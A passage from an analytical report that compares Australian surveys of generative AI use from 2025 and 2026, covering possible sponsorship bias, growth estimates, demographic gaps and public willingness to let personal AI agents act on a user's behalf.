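Much of the research on company funding comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical research organisation Cochrane, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable results about a quarter more often and favourable conclusions about a third more often. Their methods were no worse by the usual tests, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

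An opinion survey differs greatly from a drug trial, so the effect of sponsorship could be larger or smaller here. The medical evidence still suggests looking closely at which questions were chosen and how the answers were interpreted, since a sponsored study can have sound methods and still favour the sponsor.

Some of the choices in the ANU report favoured AI. The questions about work and study invited users to agree that it helped, and none of the published questions asked whether it had wasted their time or introduced errors. The choice of early adopters for the interviews, the absence of distrust from the list of limits and the word "meaningful" in the executive summary also favour AI. Researchers without company backing often make the same choices, so these are reasons to read the report carefully but not signs of interference.

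The definition that respondents read did not name Google's Gemini. This also counts against interference, because the omission would be odd if Google had closely controlled the questionnaire. Gemini does appear in the list of examples in ANU's release.

The report also includes findings that a technology company would be unlikely to publicise. Fewer than half of respondents trusted technology companies with generative AI, and concern about personal data was the most common reason for limiting its use. Most wanted the government to govern the technology, contrary to DIGI's view that the existing rules were enough. In her interview with Banfield, Herrington criticised large American models for reflecting "white, male, American-centric values". She wanted the government to invest, in partnership with industry, in models developed in Australia.

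The headline figure was slightly below the result of Google's own survey a year earlier, so it did not obviously help Google. But a low figure can also help a company that wants governments to promote adoption.

A survey by Hegarty and colleagues, which had no connection with Google, also found that almost half of Australians had used generative AI, with similar gaps by age and education. The partnership between ANU and Google therefore probably did not distort the report's results on who had used it.

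That reassurance does not cover the benefits users reported or the policy recommendations, which depend more on the researchers' choices. Readers would need the full questionnaire and the terms of the agreement with Google to judge those. Readers of Gillespie and colleagues' study, by contrast, know KPMG's role in it.

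## What later counts found, January to November 2026

By the middle of 2026, about half of Australians used AI every week and about a quarter used it every day. The ANU survey's figures from October 2025 were much lower, but most of the gap comes from differences in the surveys' questions and samples. Use probably grew by about 10 percentage points in the year to October 2026, though this is only an estimate because none of the later surveys repeated ANU's question.

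### The surveys from January to September

The Safe AI Campaign poll of January 2026 included the question "Do you use AI tools for work and/or personal use?" Of the respondents, 58% did, with 51% using them personally and 33% for work. Among users, 41% used AI at least once a day, 34% a few times a week and 9% once a week. That means 49% of all adults used AI at least weekly and 24% at least daily. The question was not limited to generative AI, but most respondents evidently had chatbots in mind, since 73% of users regularly used ChatGPT, 35% Gemini and 28% Copilot.

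Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools* (2026) has by far the largest sample. In weekly interviews between January and March, the company asked 14,646 people aged 14 and over about AI. In an average four weeks, 58%, equivalent to 13.6 million Australians, used an AI tool. ChatGPT was used by 45%, Gemini by 21%, Copilot by 17%, the image and design tool Canva Magic Studio by 6% and Claude by 3%. Roy Morgan counted Gemini only when people actively used it and left out the version built into Google Search, so its count is the closest of the 2026 surveys to ANU's "deliberate use".

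Far fewer people got their news from chatbots. The University of Canberra's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 9% of Australians used chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year. YouGov carried out the fieldwork between 6 January and 20 February.

Telsyte produced the highest figures. It surveyed 2,023 people aged 16 and over online in April and May and estimated that 17.4 million Australians, or 77% of that age group, used AI. Of these, 14.3 million (63% of the age group) used it at least monthly and 5.2 million (23%) used it daily. Two-thirds of users, or 51% of the age group, used it at least weekly.

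Telsyte included AI features built into phones and other devices, such as Apple Intelligence (3.9 million users) and Samsung's Galaxy AI (3.1 million), so someone who used a phone's AI to touch up a photograph could count as a user. Telsyte also found 2.9 million users of Claude, nearly four times Roy Morgan's 777,000, and phone features cannot explain that difference. Its survey panel may have attracted people keen on technology. Some of the people it counted also used AI less than once a month, so a four-week count would miss many of them.

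The University of Canberra ran another survey, of 2,000 adults, in August and September. It found that 51% used generative AI weekly, 28% used it daily, and 34% trusted ChatGPT.

*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) gives the same two usage figures, 51% weekly and 28% daily, as the average for the six countries that the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024. Australia is not one of the six, though it was among the nine countries in the 2026 survey. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September, so the Canberra results may come from the same Australian sample. Australia may have matched the average, or someone may have given the average as the Australian result by mistake. The 51% is plausible for Australia either way, because the Safe AI Campaign and Telsyte surveys produced almost the same weekly figure.

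Low trust in ChatGPT is compatible with high use, because people can find a chatbot convenient and usually right without being ready to say that they trust it. In the Safe AI Campaign poll, 60% of adults and 83% of users thought that AI's answers were mostly or highly reliable. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon 2026) reports that 64% of people chose faster and easier answers as the main reason for using AI, compared with 21% who chose more reliable information.

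### The 13.6 million "daily" users

In October, Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency that studies the labour market, published its annual report. According to Xinhua's *Over 13 mln Australians use AI in daily lives* (2026), the agency estimated that 13.6 million Australians used AI "on a daily basis", including 74% of those aged 25 to 34 and 72% of those aged 35 to 49.

All three numbers match Roy Morgan's for use in an average four weeks. Most likely, the agency took them from Roy Morgan, and either it or Xinhua reported use over four weeks as daily use. Xinhua's story also says that people use AI "in their daily lives", a phrase that could easily have caused the confusion.

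The daily figure is also implausible, because it would mean that 58% of people aged 14 and over used AI every day, at least twice the share in any of the other surveys. The 13.6 million is therefore not a new count and cannot be used to measure growth between March and October.

### The counts compared

The table orders the results by how much use each survey required. ANU's weekly and daily figures probably cover only use at home.

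| | ANU | Safe AI Campaign | Roy Morgan | Telsyte | University of Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan–March 2026 | April–May 2026 | Aug–Sept 2026 |
| Sample | 3,577 adults | 2,010 adults | 14,646 aged 14+ | 2,023 aged 16+ | 2,000 adults |
| Any use | 49% (ever used) | 58% (currently use) | – | 77% (includes AI in devices) | – |
| Monthly | – | – | 58% (past four weeks) | 63% | – |
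| Weekly | 25% | 49% | – | 51% | 51% |
| Daily | 4% | 24% | – | 23% | 28% |

The 2026 surveys report similar levels of regular use, but the ANU survey's results differ from theirs. Some of the gap in daily use comes from the answer options. ANU's respondents could choose "most days", which suits someone who uses a chatbot at work from Monday to Friday. The Safe AI Campaign's survey had no option between "once a day" and "a few times a week", so some of the same people would have picked "once a day". But counting "most days" as daily would raise ANU's figure only to 13%.

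### How much use has grown

The most reliable evidence of growth comes from organisations that asked the same survey question twice. Telsyte's earlier percentages below are approximate because it published the changes in millions of people.

| Survey | Period | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Campaign | Aug 2025 – Jan 2026 | Any current use | 57% | 58% |
| | | Daily | 22% | 24% |
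| Telsyte | June 2025 – May 2026 | Any use | 51% | 77% |
| | | Daily | 9% | 23% |
| Simon and colleagues, six other countries | mid-2025 – Sept 2026 | Weekly | 34% | 51% |
| | | Daily | 16% | 28% |

The two Australian series show very different rates of growth because their 2025 figures differ. In mid-2025 Telsyte put daily use at 9% and the Safe AI Campaign put it at 22%, but their 2026 figures are one point apart. Telsyte's figures may overstate the growth. Phone makers were adding AI features to new models, so people would become users when they replaced their phones, and Telsyte did not say in its announcement whether it had counted such features the same way in 2025. The campaign's figures could understate the growth, since they cover only five months and end in January. With about 2,000 people in each poll, sampling error alone could hide a true rise of up to four points.

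Weekly use in the six other countries grew by about 15 points a year, which is between the two. Google's and auDA's surveys each measured a rise of 11 points in their latest year before the ANU survey. A reasonable estimate is therefore that use in Australia rose by about 10 points between October 2025 and October 2026, although anything from five to 20 is possible. That would bring the share who had ever used generative AI, as ANU measured it, to about 59%.

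#### What explains the rest of the difference

Roy Morgan's 58% is nine points above ANU's 48.6%. The surveys were four months apart, so at the estimated rate of about nine points a year, growth would account for three of those points. Roy Morgan also included people aged 14 to 17, which accounts for about half a point. Two-thirds of them used AI, but they make up only about one in 20 of the population Roy Morgan covered.

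The remaining five or six points must come from the question or the sample. Roy Morgan's measure was stricter, since ANU's "ever used" also includes people who have stopped. The two surveys must therefore have reached different kinds of people, or Roy Morgan's respondents must have recalled their use better, perhaps because the company asked about individual tools. The Safe AI Campaign's poll similarly found that 57% of adults were using AI in August 2025, two months before ANU found that fewer than half had ever tried generative AI.

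Weekly use appears to have doubled, from 25% in the ANU survey to 51%. About 10 points of that 26-point rise are probably real growth in use. Up to 10 more come from people who use AI weekly at work but not at home, whom the ANU figure seems to leave out. The other six or more would again come from differences in the survey panels and question wording. By the Safe AI Campaign's measure, 46% of adults were already using AI weekly in August 2025.

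### Testing the respondents' own forecast

If every non-user in the ANU survey who expected to start had done so, and nobody else had, 67% of adults would have used generative AI by October 2026. Telsyte's figure was already higher by May, at 77%, but it includes AI features in devices, which ANU had told its respondents to leave out. Roy Morgan's 58% and the University of Canberra's 51% are lower, but they leave out people who had tried AI and rarely used it. Almost all of the non-users who expected to start said they would use it only "a little", so many could have started as planned and still not appeared in a count of weekly users.

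Weekly use provides another test of the forecast. In Telsyte's survey, 66% of users were weekly users. If the same was true of the Canberra sample, where 51% of people used generative AI weekly, about 77% had used it at some time. In the Safe AI Campaign's poll, 84% of users were weekly users, which would imply 61%, though that poll counted only current AI users. The forecast of 67% lies between these two estimates.

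The forecast was about right on the level of use but probably too high on growth. Use as ANU measured it would have had to rise by 18 points in a year to match the forecast, but the estimated rise was 10. If ANU had repeated its survey in October 2026, it would more likely have found a figure near 60%. That would mean that a little over half of those who planned to start had done so, or that others had started in their place.

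People who already used generative AI seem to have underestimated how much more they would use it. Only 17.9% of users in the ANU survey expected to use it substantially more over the next year. In a Telsyte survey the following autumn, 35% of AI users said they used AI significantly more than a year earlier.

### Whether the gaps have narrowed

#### Age

Older people were still much less likely to use AI. Roy Morgan found the highest use among people aged 25 to 34 (74%) and 35 to 49 (72%), slightly ahead of those aged 18 to 24 (68%). Use fell to 50% among people aged 50 to 64 and 31% among those aged 65 and over.

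That last figure is about twice ANU's for the same age group, so the gap between the youngest and oldest adults seems to have shrunk by more than 10 points within months. But figures for older people depend so much on the method that the surveys cannot show how far the gap has closed. The Safe AI Campaign poll found that only 27% of people aged 60 and over used AI, though that group should use it more than the over-65s do. Ipsos iris had metered 40% of people over 65 visiting AI sites and apps as early as April 2025.

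Older users also used AI less often. The last column multiplies the Safe AI Campaign's first two percentages.

| Age | Used AI | Users who used it daily | Daily users as a share of the age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 77% | 44% | 34% |
| 30–44 | 74% | 45% | 33% |
| 45–59 | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 60 and over | 27% | 25% | 7% |

People under 30 were nearly three times as likely as those over 60 to use AI at all, but about five times as likely to use it every day. So even if most older people eventually try a chatbot, a large gap in regular use could remain.

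Copilot was an exception to the usual age pattern. Roy Morgan found that 18% of people aged 50 to 64 used it, compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 24. Many people probably have it because their employer supplies Microsoft's office software, so workplaces may be introducing AI to older people who would not have sought it out.

#### Gender, education and place

There was no gender gap in use to close, since neither ANU nor Roy Morgan had found one.

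The 2026 evidence on education is international. Simon and colleagues found that people with more education and higher incomes were still more likely to use generative AI across the nine countries, including Australia. Neither Roy Morgan nor Telsyte published use by education, so there is no later Australian figure to compare with ANU's.

The gap between cities and the rest of the country probably persists too. In the Safe AI Campaign poll, 54% of AI users in cities used AI daily, compared with 41% of all AI users. These figures measure how often users turned to AI, so they don't show whether people outside the cities had become more likely to start using it.

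### Personal AI agents

Herrington and colleagues asked about models that produce content in response to a prompt, which matched most people's experience of AI in October 2025. Personal agents reached a mass market only after the survey. A user gives an agent access to accounts such as email or a calendar, and the agent carries out tasks, sometimes without a new instruction each time.

An agent that pays a bill or moves an appointment has not produced content in the usual sense, so someone who used one could be unsure how to answer ANU's question. A future survey would need separate questions about agents. It would also need to define deliberate use for cases where a person sets up an agent once and it then works in the background for months.

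In October 2026, the market research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 Australian adults about personal AI agents. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% would consider using one, 51% would not and 23% were unsure. Men were slightly more willing than women (28% against 24%). Age made a much larger difference. Among people under 30, 38% would consider using one, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 55 and 12% of those over 55.

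Conjointly also listed ten tasks and asked which ones people would let an agent do without checking with them first.

| Task | Would allow it without approval |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Reserve a table at a restaurant | 17% |
| Book flights or holidays | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |
| None of the ten tasks | 50% |

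Willingness fell as soon as a task involved spending money. Keeping the final say makes some difference. Telsyte found that 39% of people would let AI complete tasks if they could approve the last step, rising to 66% among those who used AI every day. Few would give an agent the access it needs, however. Some were comfortable with AI seeing their calendar (32%) or email (24%), but no more than 12% were comfortable with it using their payment methods.

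Some people had already gone further than these answers suggest. Telsyte reports that 27% of AI users, or about one in five people aged 16 and over, had used AI to complete tasks on their behalf. Its examples include managing an inbox but also comparing products, which an ordinary chatbot can do, so the figure probably overstates the use of agents. Simon gives a stricter measure. In the nine countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 14% had used an agent for a real task in the past week and 13% had tried one as an experiment.

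Attitudes could change quickly once people have seen an agent work. Most of Conjointly's respondents had probably never used one, just as most Australians had not used ChatGPT when surveys first asked about it. Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions and found them somewhat more open to agents. Of these, 32% would consider using one and 40% would not trust one with any of the ten tasks. The difference was larger among people who owned or worked for businesses that serve consumers. In this group, 48% of Americans would consider letting personal agents deal with their business, compared with 34% of the 359 Australians.
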